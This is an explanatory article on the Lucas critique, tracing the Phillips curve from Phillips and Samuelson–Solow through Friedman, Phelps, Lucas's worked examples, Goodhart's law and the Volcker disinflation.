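# The Lucas critique and models that break when policy changes behavior

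## How economic models came to guide policy, and the trade-off they promised

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about using past data to judge new policies. The American economist Robert Lucas gave it its standard form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that people decide what to do partly by what they expect the government to do, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. AI systems that plan with models learned from past data have the same problem.

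The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose a country has stable prices and 5.5 percent unemployment. Its records show that unemployment was lower in years when prices rose faster, and a line fitted to those records puts unemployment at 3 percent when inflation is 4.5 percent. The government decides that the jobs are worth the inflation, so it spends more and the central bank lets credit expand. For a year or two unemployment falls, much as the line predicted. Then workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment drifts back toward 5.5 percent, but the inflation remains. The line correctly described years in which people did not expect such inflation, but the policy changed what they expected.

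### What a policy model does

An econometric model is a set of equations whose numbers come from data. One equation might relate household spending to income, another the growth of wages to unemployment. Economic theory suggests which quantities belong in each equation. Economists usually estimate the size of each effect by regression, a statistical method that finds the numbers, called coefficients, that bring the equation closest to the observed data. If households tend to spend 80 cents more when their income is a dollar higher, with the other measured quantities held equal, the coefficient on income is 0.8. The letter θ stands for all the behavioral coefficients, the estimated numbers that describe how people respond to current and past conditions.

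To evaluate a policy, the model builder feeds in a path for the variables that the government controls, such as tax rates or the money supply, and runs the equations forward period by period. The builder then repeats the run with a different path and compares the results. Lucas described how model builders applied this method to inflation. They simulated a range of hypothetical policies, recorded the average inflation and unemployment from each run, and plotted the pairs. They called the resulting line a "long-run Phillips curve". Every run uses the same parameters, θ, so the comparison is valid only if the real θ would also stay the same across those policies.

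That depends on what the coefficients reflect. A wage equation may show that wages grow by about 3 percent a year when 2 percent of workers are unemployed. That figure combines the effects of employers' need for staff, workers' wish for a better living, and everyone's expectations about next year's prices. Economists call such an equation a reduced-form relation, meaning that it fits the observed data without separating people's aims and constraints from their expectations about policy. If price expectations hardly varied during the sample period, the data offer almost no way to estimate their effect.

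Because expectations matter, we also need to distinguish a single action, such as one interest rate cut, from a policy rule. A policy rule is a stable pattern by which a policymaker responds to what it observes. For example, a central bank might raise its interest rate by one and a half points whenever inflation rises by one point. The letter λ stands for the numbers in the rule, in this case the one and a half, and a regime is a period during which one rule is in force. A shopkeeper who has seen the bank respond to every burst of inflation has reason to expect the next one to fade, and will set prices accordingly. One surprise rate cut may barely change that expectation, but a new rule will change it once people notice the rule.

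### From a curve for British wages to a menu

The trade-off between inflation and unemployment entered policy debate by way of wages. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change*, plotted the yearly change in British money wages against unemployment for the years 1861 to 1913. Phillips expected employers to bid wages up quickly when few workers were idle, and workers to resist cuts when many were, so the relation ought to be steep at low unemployment and flat at high unemployment. To separate the level of unemployment from the effect of its rising or falling, Phillips sorted the years into six groups by unemployment, averaged each group, and fitted a curve to the averages:

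wage growth = 9.638 × U^(−1.394) − 0.900

Here U is the unemployment rate, and both sides are in percent. At 2 percent unemployment the curve gives wage growth of about 2.8 percent a year, and at roughly 5.5 percent unemployment it gives none. If output per worker grows by 2 percent a year, wages can grow at the same pace without pushing up prices. On that assumption, Phillips estimated that prices would be stable at an unemployment rate of a little under 2.5 percent.

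The curve then fit later data remarkably well. In the 1920s British governments held down demand to force prices lower and restore the pound's pre-war value in gold. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94 percent and wages fell by 0.60 percent a year, while the pre-1914 curve gives a fall of 0.56 percent. For the 1950s Phillips allowed for a seven-month delay in the response of wages to unemployment, and the points for 1950 and for 1953 to 1957 lay almost exactly on the old curve. The relation had apparently held through two world wars and a deliberate change in policy. Phillips still described the conclusions as tentative and called for much more detailed research.

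The American evidence was messier. In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, Samuelson and Solow (1960) drew the same kind of diagram for the United States and found widely scattered points. Wages had risen through much of the mass unemployment of the 1930s, and the whole relation seemed to have moved upward after the Second World War. Earlier in the century, wages had stopped rising at 4 or 5 percent unemployment; by the 1950s the figure looked more like 8 percent. Samuelson and Solow nonetheless used the diagram to draw a curve for prices, allowing for productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year. They captioned it a "menu of choice" and marked two points on it, the same two that the imaginary government above was choosing between. At the first, prices were stable and unemployment was about 5.5 percent. At the second, prices rose by about 4.5 percent a year and unemployment was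 3 percent. According to work by the historian of economics Kevin Hoover, summarized in Vansteenberghe's *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), the curve was not based on a regression. The figures were guesses, and Samuelson and Solow described them that way.

Samuelson and Solow also warned, directly after the figure, that the menu applied only to the next few years, and that policy in those years "might cause it to shift in a definite way". They thought it could shift in either direction. Years of weak demand might lower people's expectations of rising wages and prices, and so allow higher employment with stable prices later. Or weak demand might leave a growing number of people unemployable, so that keeping prices stable would require even more unemployment. They had no evidence favoring either outcome and declined to choose.

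### Why lasting inflation buys no lasting jobs

Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 made expectations central to the analysis of the trade-off. Workers care about what a wage will buy, and firms care about the wage relative to the price of what they sell. A 4 percent raise is generous if prices will stay flat, but it amounts to a pay cut if they will rise by 5 percent. Phillips had related unemployment to money wages. Vansteenberghe recounts that Friedman saw a basic defect in this, because the curve assumed that people expected stable prices.

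When the government pursues 3 percent unemployment, prices rise faster in the first year than anyone had planned for. Workers see their money wages going up and do not at once realize that prices have gone up more. The encyclopedia entry in Econlib, an online economics library, calls this mistake by its usual name, money illusion. Workers willingly supply more labor, labor becomes cheaper for firms relative to the prices they charge, and unemployment falls. After a while workers anticipate the higher inflation and insist on raises that keep up with it. The purchasing power of wages and the unemployment rate then return to their old levels, while prices keep rising at the new rate.

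Friedman called the level to which unemployment returns the natural rate. Phelps defined the equivalent level as the one at which actual inflation equals expected inflation, so that nobody has reason to revise their expectations. To hold unemployment below this level, a government must keep surprising people, which takes higher inflation each time their expectations catch up. Each expected rate of inflation therefore has its own short-run curve, and there is no trade-off in the long run. Policy can still affect unemployment while expectations adjust. Friedman guessed that the first effects of an unexpected rise in inflation would last two to five years, and that full adjustment might take a couple of decades.

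The argument may also explain why Phillips's curve had looked so durable. If people expected roughly stable prices for most of a century, the part of wage setting that depends on expected inflation hardly changed, which would have kept the fitted curve in place. This explanation fits the years before 1914 better than the 1950s, when retail prices rose in every year that Phillips tabulated. Perhaps people attributed those increases to the 1949 devaluation and the Korean War and expected them to stop. Phillips had no data on expectations, so the good fit in the 1950s doesn't show whether they did.

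Scholars disagree about how many economists ever believed in a lasting menu. Humphrey (1986), in a history of the curve, wrote that economists widely interpreted the price version of the curve as a stable and enduring trade-off. Lucas gave Phillips and Samuelson and Solow most of the credit for bringing the trade-off to the center of policy discussion. In *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, Forder reviewed what economists wrote in the 1960s about the 1960 article and found that they did not take it as a case for inflationary policy. In a 2014 book, Forder argued that the familiar story, in which the profession embraced the menu until Friedman and Phelps refuted it, is a later construction.

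Forder is plainly right about what Samuelson and Solow wrote, but however economists read their article, econometric models repeatedly produced a permanent trade-off. Lucas found it already built into the 1955 version of Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger's well-known model of the American economy, three years before Phillips published. In 1970, Robert Gordon estimated that each point of past inflation added only 0.45 of a point to current inflation, whereas Friedman and Phelps's argument implied a full point. Gordon concluded, in a passage that Vansteenberghe quotes, that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher but eventually stable inflation.

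### Relations that survive a change

The worry that a relation that fits the data well might fail when policy changes is older than the Phillips curve. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), using the term "autonomy", which he borrowed from Ragnar Frisch. A relation is more autonomous the wider the range of changes elsewhere that it would survive. Haavelmo's example was a car driven on a flat, dry road, where a driver could record the top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The resulting relation may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at any chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works and can fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has very little autonomy because it holds only while many other things hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much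 more, since they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

Haavelmo also gave an economic example that comes very close to the later argument about policy. In a simple model of savers, firms and banks, prices rise whenever the banks lend more than savers deposit, which happens when the banks hold the interest rate below the level that would balance the two. Suppose that for some years the banks keep raising the rate whenever lending outruns deposits, to protect their own liquidity. Prices and the interest rate then climb together, because excess lending drives both. An analyst with only the data from those years would find a neat relation between the two and might advise the banks to bring prices down by cutting the rate. In the model, a cut would lead to still more lending and faster inflation. The fitted relation was accurate but depended on the banks' rule,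 so it could not be used to judge a different rule.

Haavelmo added that no formal method will identify which equation will still hold after a change of policy. Choosing it requires knowledge of how banks and firms behave. A long record does not settle the question either, since a relation with little autonomy can persist for decades if nothing disturbs it. A speaker at the later *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* similarly said that some underlying parameter may link the past to a new economic regime, even as the average value of one variable given another changes.

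Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas later named as a forerunner, argued in 1953 that how much of the economy an adviser must account for depends on the decision. In a case of the kind he used, a monopolist pays a tax on every unit sold. If the tax is going to stay the same, the firm can choose its output from a curve fitted to its own past outputs and profits, without a theory of its customers. If the tax is about to rise by a dollar, the firm can still use the old curve after subtracting a dollar for each unit, as long as customers' demand stays the same. The government has a harder problem if it wants to predict revenue from the new rate, because that depends on how far the firm will cut its output. If the rate has never varied, there is no past response to measure, so the government has to work out the response from the firm's aim, its costs and the demand it faces. This requires a structural model,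 which derives behavior from aims, constraints and expectations, and so can derive it again under a new policy.

Economists now call this principle Marschak's maxim. Under it, the analyst identifies the quantities a decision depends on and estimates those. Vansteenberghe notes that often a combination of parameters is enough and is easier to determine than each parameter alone. By this standard, a finance minister who plans to continue the policy of the past fifty years can forecast wages with Phillips's curve as it stands, but one who plans to raise inflation permanently also needs to know how the people who bargain over wages form their expectations and how soon they will change them.

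## Lucas's argument: estimated behavior depends on the policy in force

Lucas turned this kind of worry into an objection to policy models in general. According to Sargent's *Critique and consequence* (2024), he first presented it at the inaugural Carnegie-Rochester conference in the spring of 1973. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that model builders had the economy's current equations exactly right. A new policy would still change the true equations, so even a perfect description of the old ones could give the wrong answer.

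### The standard view

Lucas wrote the method that policy models had in common as a single equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is a list of numbers describing the economy in period t, such as income, prices and unemployment. The list x(t) holds the variables that come from outside the model, including those the government sets, and e(t) stands for random shocks. F is the form of the equations, and θ is the set of behavioral coefficients. The equation uses these inputs to calculate the value of y in the next period.

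The path for x can be anything. A government could hold a tax rate at 20 percent for thirty years, raise and lower it in alternate years, or set it by lottery, and the modeler would use the same θ each time. Lucas called this the central assumption of the method.

If the assumption held, more data would always help, because every year would provide information about the same θ, and data from years of extreme policy would help most. Accurate short-term forecasts would also be good evidence that the model could be used to evaluate policies. For a model to predict the next quarter well, its F and θ must be nearly right and the shocks must be small. If F and θ never change, the same equations should also work for a policy that lasts decades. The large models of the 1960s and early 1970s did forecast well, which seemed to support the policy advice economists drew from them.

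### Why good forecasts were no evidence

Forecasters did not behave as if the parameters θ were fixed. They rarely checked their equations against the yearly figures for 1929 to 1946, although these were easy to get and covered the Depression and the war. They kept re-estimating their equations, especially those for wages and prices. They also corrected equations by hand. If one had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant term by the average of the recent errors before the next forecast. Lucas noted that the forecasters who ran the Wharton model, a large model of the American economy, used such corrections to forecast more accurately than the published version did.

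Lucas thought these habits were sensible, since it would be foolish to keep using an equation that a newer one outperforms. But they suggested that the coefficients were drifting. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a model in which they do:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + a random step

A forecaster in such a world should give recent data the most weight and adjust the estimates after each error, which is roughly what professional forecasters were doing.

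Suppose the coefficient on income in a spending equation is 0.8 today and moves by a random step of about 0.02 each quarter. Next quarter it will almost certainly still be close to 0.8, so a forecast made with 0.8 will be good. But its typical distance from 0.8 grows with the square root of the number of quarters, reaching about 0.2 after 100 quarters and increasing without limit. The model can therefore forecast next quarter accurately and still be useless for estimating the lasting effects of a policy.

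Lucas doubted that the drift was only a temporary problem with new models, because he thought he knew where much of it came from. The big models were barely ten years old, and he acknowledged that their builders might have been closing in on the true coefficients and wrote that he would not be sorry if they were.

### Two effects of one policy change

The equations in F describe decisions, such as how much a household spends or whether a firm buys a machine. A firm cannot make that decision without some view of future prices and taxes. If it knows only that tax rates may follow any path, it cannot work out the best choice. So a coefficient that describes how firms invest reflects the view of the future those firms held.

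Keeping θ fixed under a new policy therefore assumes that this view stays the same while the policy changes. A firm that has seen the same tax rate for twenty years, and borrows on that basis, would have to keep expecting a constant rate after the government began changing it every spring. Lucas called the assumption extreme and considered the usual policy simulations meaningless without it.

He replaced the arbitrary path for x with a policy rule, and let the coefficients depend on it:

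x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

G is the form of the rule, λ is its parameters (such as the 1.5 in the central bank's rule), and η(t) is a random departure from it. The behavioral coefficients are written θ(λ) because they depend on the rule.

A policy change is now a change in λ. It changes the values of the policy variables, because the government responds differently to events, and it changes how people respond to those values, because they have revised what they expect. The standard method includes only the first effect. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes this omission as letting policy rules change without letting expectations respond, and sets out a way to rerun existing models with expectations that respond to the rules.

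To judge a new rule, an economist needs to know the function θ(λ), but data from a single regime give its value at only one point. Finding the rest requires data from several regimes or a structural model from which to derive the coefficients. Lucas granted that some of the drift in the coefficients has causes other than policy. New technology, for example, shifts the relation between firms' inputs and their output, and he thought a random walk probably described those shifts well. But he argued that the drift caused by policy is systematic, so treating it as random leads to large errors.

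### Spending out of an announced supplement

Lucas's easiest example is household spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a constant share, k, of their permanent income. Permanent income is the steady yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the income they expect to receive, with later years counting for less. A discount factor of 0.95 means a dollar due next year counts as 95 cents today.

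Households have to forecast their income, and John Muth had worked out a case in which the best forecast is simple. Each year's income has a lasting part, which moves by random steps, and a passing part, such as a few months of overtime. Households see only the total. Their best forecast for every future year is then a weighted average of present and past incomes, in which each year counts w times as much as the year after it. If w is 0.6, this year's income gets a weight of 40 percent, last year's 24 percent and the year before's 14.4 percent. (Lucas called this weight λ, but it has nothing to do with the parameters of a policy rule.)

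Assume that households really do forecast this way. This is an application of rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts equal the best forecasts the model itself implies, given what they know. Writing β for the discount factor, their spending follows

spending = k × [(1 − β) × this year's income + β × weighted average of present and past incomes]

plus some random variation. An econometrician who observes these households for many years will find that the equation fits well, and might arrive at it by trial and error without having heard of permanent income.

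Now the government announces that it will pay each household an extra 100 a year forever, and people believe it. Take k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and w = 0.6. Permanent income rises by 100 at once, so spending rises by 90. The fitted equation, however, treats the supplement like any other rise in income, most of which might be temporary. It predicts:

- In the first year, 0.9 × 100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 38.7.
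- In the second year, 0.9 × 100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.64) = 59.2.

The 0.64 is the sum of the weights on the two years the supplement has been paid. The prediction reaches 83 by the fifth year and continues toward 90. A government that wanted to fight a recession with the payment would have been misled in the early years, which mattered most to it.

The error can be permanent. If the supplement grows by 1 percent a year, households take the future growth into account as soon as they hear of it, while the equation only averages past payments. With the same numbers, the prediction settles at about 80 percent of the true effect.

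For a temporary measure, the equation errs in the other direction. Suppose the government adds a surcharge of 100 to each household's taxes for one year. Permanent income falls by 5 and spending by 4.5, but the equation predicts that spending will fall by 38.7. Lucas used a temporary surcharge to answer advisers who hoped that θ would change slowly enough for their models to stay reliable over the next few quarters. In this example, households respond differently from the first day. He added that even a slow change does harm later, which advisers leave out when they look only a few quarters ahead.

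The same example shows what the function θ(λ) looks like. Suppose the government begins to pay random supplements, positive in some years and negative in others, with an average of zero. The policy parameter λ is the variance of these payments, a measure of how widely they are spread. They make this year's income a worse guide to future income, so households should give it less weight. Muth's result can be written as

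(1 − w)² / w = variance of the lasting steps / variance of the passing part

With w = 0.6, the ratio is about 0.27. If the payments double the variance of the passing part, the ratio halves and w rises to about 0.70. An extra 100 of income then raises spending in the same year by 30.5 instead of 38.7. (Lucas writes that the extra noise lowers the weight, but the formula in his footnote implies that it raises it.) Average spending stays the same, so checking only the average would not reveal that the old equation exaggerates how much spending varies.

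An analyst who knows how these households forecast can calculate the new coefficient before the government makes any payments. This is why Lucas described the standard forecast as correctable as well as incorrect. But if households use a cruder rule of thumb, Muth's formula will give the wrong θ(λ).

### A tax credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The credit works best against a recession if firms expect it to end, because they then have a reason to buy now instead of later. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such tax measures affect investment. Lucas praised their work as the best current research of its kind, but the study implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent.

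For example, a firm might buy a $1,000 machine that wears out by 15 percent each year. The firm's cost of capital, the yearly return it must earn for its investors and lenders, is 14 percent. Firms can sell used machines at prices that reflect the cost of a new one. Without a tax credit, a year's use of the machine costs $290, made up of $140 for finance and $150 for wear.

A permanent 10 percent credit cuts the price to $900 this year and every year after. Finance then costs $126 and wear costs $135, so the year's use costs $261, which is $29 less than without the credit.

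Now suppose the credit will be gone next year. The firm again pays $900, and finance again costs $126. But a year later new machines cost $1,000, so the remaining 85 percent of this one is worth $850. The firm loses only $50 in value, which brings the cost of the year's use to $176. If instead a credit will begin next year, a firm that buys now at full price will have a machine worth only $765 a year later. The year's use then costs $375, so a firm that knows the credit is coming has good reason to wait.

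In Lucas's model, the stock of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this yearly cost. The effect of switching the credit on therefore depends on how often firms expect it:

| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Fall | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once it is | $290 | $261 | $29 | 1 |
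| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $307 | $176 | $131 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | $375 | $176 | $199 | 6.9 |

The general formula does not depend on the size of the credit. Let r be the cost of capital and δ the rate of depreciation. Let q be the chance that the credit comes on next year if it is off now, and p the chance that it stays on if it is on now. The effect, relative to that of a permanent credit, is

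[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

For a credit that is on in alternate years, q is 1 and p is 0, which gives 1.99 / 0.29, or about 7. For a credit that is off for five years and on for one, q is 1/5 and p is 0, which gives 1.31 / 0.29, or about 4.5. A constant tax on profits changes all the dollar effects by the same factor, so it drops out of the ratios.

These numbers compare years with and without the credit under one regime, and part of the gap arises because firms hold back investment in the years without it. Lucas pointed out that they do not measure the effect of introducing such a regime where there had been no credit. In the same model, an unexpected one-year credit that nobody expects to return would cut the yearly cost from $290 to $176. Its effect would still be about four times that of a permanent credit.

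The ratios also depend on Lucas's simplifying assumption that firms reach their desired stock of equipment within a year. Real firms must order machines, wait for delivery and install them, so they cannot fit so much investment into the year of the credit. If the calculation used two-year periods, with the credit alternating every two years, the highest ratio would fall from about 7 to about 3.5. Lucas acknowledged in a footnote that the length of the period was crucial, but still concluded that a temporary credit might well have several times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's estimates indicated. The calculation supports that conclusion as an order of magnitude, but it does not estimate the effect of any actual credit.

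Lucas did not estimate the effect of the investment tax credit that Hall and Jorgenson had studied, which dated from 1962. He would have needed to know what rule firms believed the government was following, and the policy was so new that they may have had no settled belief.

### What can still be evaluated

Lucas therefore limited his claim to policy rules that people understand. If a government announces a rule and keeps to it, an economist can work out what people will expect and how they will behave. He thought economists could make good numerical assessments of taxes that respond to the business cycle in a stable way written into law. The same condition applies to his remaining example, the Phillips curve, because economists can forecast the effects of a new inflation policy only if people know the policy.

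If a government changes policy through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people find out gradually and may at first notice only that policy has become more erratic. The coefficients may then move in ways that nobody can predict from past data. Lucas admitted that his own approach could not forecast the effects of such a policy, and he doubted that any future model could. The economist Franklin Fisher had objected that a government may fool all the people some of the time. Lucas agreed but replied that this did not help the standard method, because nobody knows how people who are fooled will forecast their incomes. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

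Lucas claimed that outsiders can predict people's responses to a policy only when both groups have the same understanding of what the policy is. He did not claim that people understand a new policy at once, or that he had shown that fixed rules produce better results than the judgment of a capable official. The official might do better than any rule, but nobody could use a model to establish this in advance.

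Estimates from past data may be more reliable for small, unannounced policy changes than Lucas allowed. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that people who look ahead would notice if a central bank's surprises kept departing from their usual pattern, and that these estimates would then fail. But it also cites Leeper and Zha's 2003 argument that the public would take a long time to detect a sufficiently modest change. On that view, economists can reasonably use the old coefficients to simulate a quarter-point surprise, but not a decade of deliberately higher inflation.

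A more awkward problem arises if governments act on economists' advice. Suppose an economist estimates how firms behave without a tax credit, then persuades the government to adopt one. Firms with rational expectations should have seen some chance of this, and those that did would already have been holding back, as in the $307 case above. The economist's data would then describe firms that half expected the new policy, while the model assumes they expected the old one to last forever. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the critique also applies to the approach of Lucas and his collaborator Thomas Sargent. Grossman proposed also modeling how the government chooses its policies. The problem is probably minor when a reform comes as a surprise but serious when people have debated it for years.

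Lucas summed up his paper as a syllogism: econometric models consist of people's best decision rules, and those rules vary with what people have to forecast, so any change in policy will systematically alter the models. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, argue that economists have since relied too heavily on this summary, as if logic alone had refuted the older models. Many of the Keynesian economists who built or defended those models accepted the principle. Franco Modigliani said that the objection was to its applications, and Edmond Malinvaud said that Lucas's small examples had shown only that the problem was possible. Lucas and Sargent themselves wrote in 1979 that whether a particular model would still hold after a change of policy is an empirical question.

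The "any" in the syllogism is too strong. In the spending example, the old equation is badly wrong about the first year of a permanent supplement but nearly right by the tenth. The argument shows that coefficients can depend on policy, and it gives a way to calculate by how much if the theory of behavior is correct. It cannot show how large the effect is in a real economy.

### Goodhart's law

People often mention the critique together with Goodhart's law, which dates from the same period. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data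 tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described this as a humorous, throwaway line that, unlike the Lucas critique, had no deeper analysis behind it. The two ideas overlap, since people who face a new target have a reason to change their behavior. But Goodhart was talking about a regularity that the authorities try to use for control, whereas Lucas's argument applies to any rule change that alters what people expect, even if nobody is targeting the relation that shifts. Goodhart's law also covers officials who change their own conduct to report success. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, considered it the more pessimistic of the two, because Lucas left economists able to forecast by working out how people will respond to the new policy. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, applied that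 remedy to scoring formulas that people try to game. They calculated how people would manipulate their data under each candidate formula before choosing one.

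## Why the Phillips curve shifts when inflation policy changes

Lucas's third example was the Phillips curve. Economists had run most of the large econometric models to check Friedman and Phelps's claim that lasting inflation does not permanently lower unemployment, and the simulations had consistently contradicted it. Lucas replied that these tests were irrelevant to the claim and built a small model to show why. In that model, an econometrician would find a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the data, although no government could exploit it for long.

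### Sellers who see only their own price

The model economy has many separate markets. Sellers immediately see the price in their own market but not the general price level. This matters because sellers care about relative prices. A baker gains by baking more if the price of bread rises by 3 percent while other prices stay the same, but not if every price rises by 3 percent.

Each seller's output follows a trend, and departures from the trend depend on what the seller believes about relative prices:

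output above trend = b × (own price − the seller's estimate of the general price level)

Prices and output are in logarithms, so small differences can be read as percentages. If the supply response, b, is 0.5, a seller who thinks their price is 1 percent above the general level supplies 0.5 percent more.

To estimate the general level, the seller starts from an expectation based on the past. The actual level differs from that expectation by a random amount with variance σ². The price in the seller's own market differs from the general level by another random amount, with variance τ². The seller sees only the two together. If the baker's price turns out 3 percent higher than expected, part of the surprise is probably general inflation and part is probably local. When both amounts are normally distributed, the best estimate attributes this share of the surprise to the seller's own market:

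s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

(Lucas calls this share θ, but here θ stands for behavioral coefficients in general.) Muth's households made the same kind of calculation when they divided a change in income into lasting and temporary parts.

A seller therefore changes output by s × b times the surprise in their own price. Across the whole economy the local differences average out, and what remains is

output above trend = s × b × (inflation − expected inflation)

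Suppose τ² is 4 and σ² is 1. Prices in a typical market differ from the general level by about 2 percent, and the general level differs from what people expected by about 1 percent. The share s is 4/5, so if b is 0.5, each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.4 percent.

### What an econometrician would find

Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent for decades, with unpredictable ups and downs, so people always expect 2 percent. The relation in the data is then

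output above trend = 0.4 × inflation − 0.8

The line will stay in place as long as policy keeps the same average and variance. Adding past inflation to the equation would not improve the fit, so the data contain no sign that expectations are involved.

According to this line, raising inflation from 2 to 10 percent would add 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 percent, to output every year. If the government raised inflation without warning, its prediction would be correct for the first year. But once people expect 10 percent inflation, the line's constant falls from −0.8 to −4, so output returns to its trend even though inflation is still 10 percent.

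The slope can change too. Suppose the new policy is also erratic, so that σ² rises from 1 to 16. The share s falls to 4/20, and the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.1. A baker who sees a 3 percent surprise now attributes only 0.6 points of it to the bread market, down from 2.4, so even unexpected inflation raises output only a little.

In the notation used earlier, the slope and the constant belong to θ, while average inflation and σ² belong to λ, the parameters of policy. Lucas expected b to be fairly stable, because it depends on how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more one year and less the next. He also saw no reason for τ² to change systematically with policy. An analyst who knew b and τ² could work out the new line in advance, provided people knew the new policy.

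The model also explains why the standard test of Friedman and Phelps's claim went wrong. Inflation usually persists from one year to the next. If half of last year's inflation carries over, people take that into account, and the fitted equation becomes

output above trend = 0.4 × inflation − 0.2 × last year's inflation − a constant

Economists calculated the long-run trade-off by adding the coefficients on inflation, which gives 0.2. They would have concluded that 8 more points of inflation raise output by 1.6 percent permanently. In the model the true figure is still zero, because the constant changes with average inflation. Sargent had made a similar objection in 1971, showing, as Vansteenberghe recounts, that tests such as Robert Gordon's assumed a particular way of forming expectations. If inflation tends to return to its average, sensible people expect only part of this year's inflation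 to continue. Gordon's finding of a coefficient below one on past inflation is then consistent with Friedman and Phelps's theory.

### Eighteen countries

Lucas had already tested the theory in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), using yearly data from 18 countries for 1951 to 1967. He tested its prediction about the slope of the Phillips curve. Where total spending is erratic, sellers should attribute most price surprises to general inflation, so extra spending should raise prices with little effect on output. He could not directly test whether higher average inflation leaves average output unchanged, because he measured output as its distance from a fitted trend, and such distances average zero under any policy.

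For each country he estimated how much an extra 1 percent of spending growth raised output in the same year. Five of the countries show the pattern and its limits:

| Country | Standard deviation of spending growth | Average inflation | Extra output from 1 percent more spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 points | 1.9% | 0.91% |
| Canada | 3.7 points | 2.4% | 0.76% |
| Sweden | 2.0 points | 3.6% | 0.29% |
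| Argentina | 12.5 points | 22.0% | 0.01% |
| Paraguay | 18.6 points | 15.7% | 0.02% |

In the United States, most of an increase in spending went into higher output in the first year, while in Argentina all of it went into higher prices. Lucas remarked that the American trade-off looked favorable "as long as it remains unused".

The evidence from the 18 countries is limited. Lucas acknowledged that he really had only two observations, a pair of countries with volatile spending and a group of sixteen with stable spending. The predicted pattern is hard to see within the stable group. Canada had the most erratic spending of the sixteen, yet changes in spending still had one of the larger effects on output there. Sweden had steadier spending and one of the smallest effects. The equations also fitted less well than economists expected of yearly data, and Argentina's explained almost none of the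 movement in output.

Argentina and Paraguay also had by far the highest average inflation. Firms that face high inflation have good reason to change their prices often, and this alone would make extra spending raise prices quickly. The 1973 test cannot distinguish this explanation from Lucas's. Under either explanation, the slope depends on policy, so the critique applies. But to calculate the slope under a new policy, an economist has to know which is right, because the slope depends on the variance of inflation in Lucas's explanation and on average inflation in the other.

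In longer historical records, the Phillips curve also shifts when the monetary system changes. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith found sizeable shifts in British and American wage equations when the behavior of inflation changed. The two largest shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates.

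### The Volcker disinflation

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, began to tighten monetary policy sharply under its chair, Paul Volcker, to bring inflation down. In Lucas's model, tightening should reduce output only while it surprises people. With a slope of 0.4, if people expect 10 percent inflation and get 4 percent, output falls 2.4 percent below its trend. It recovers as soon as they expect 4 percent.

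Some economists therefore expected a quick adjustment. The blog post *Krugman on the Volcker Disinflation* (2015) quotes Paul Krugman's later summary of models that University of Chicago economists had built on Lucas's work. According to Krugman, the models implied that unemployment should fall quickly once people realized that the Federal Reserve really was bringing inflation down.

The adjustment was slow and painful. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) reports that unemployment rose by about 5 percentage points between 1979 and 1982. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, climbed from 7 to 10 percent and did not fall to 4 percent until 1986. In *Recent Perspectives in and on Macroeconomics* (1983), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman wrote that the costly disinflation had contradicted the "central policy promise" of the new classical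 school, as economists called Lucas and his allies.

The critique suggests that if people had understood and believed the new policy, inflation should have fallen faster than the old Phillips curve predicted. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence of a direct effect on the curve, at least until 1982. He did find substantial evidence that the policy change had shifted the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond traders seem to have revised their expectations well before the change showed up in wages and prices.

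One explanation is that the people who set wages and prices did not believe the Federal Reserve. Another is that they believed it but had already signed contracts or announced prices that they could not change at once. Lucas's model leaves out the second possibility because every price in it adjusts freely. The first is compatible with his argument, which he limited to policies that people understand. Disbelief is an easy excuse after a failed prediction, but some independent evidence supports it here. According to Hazell and colleagues, professional forecasters' predictions of inflation ten years ahead rose from 7 to 8 percent and did not fall to 4 percent until 1986. Forecasters do not set wages or prices, but if they doubted the policy in 1981, many other people probably did too.

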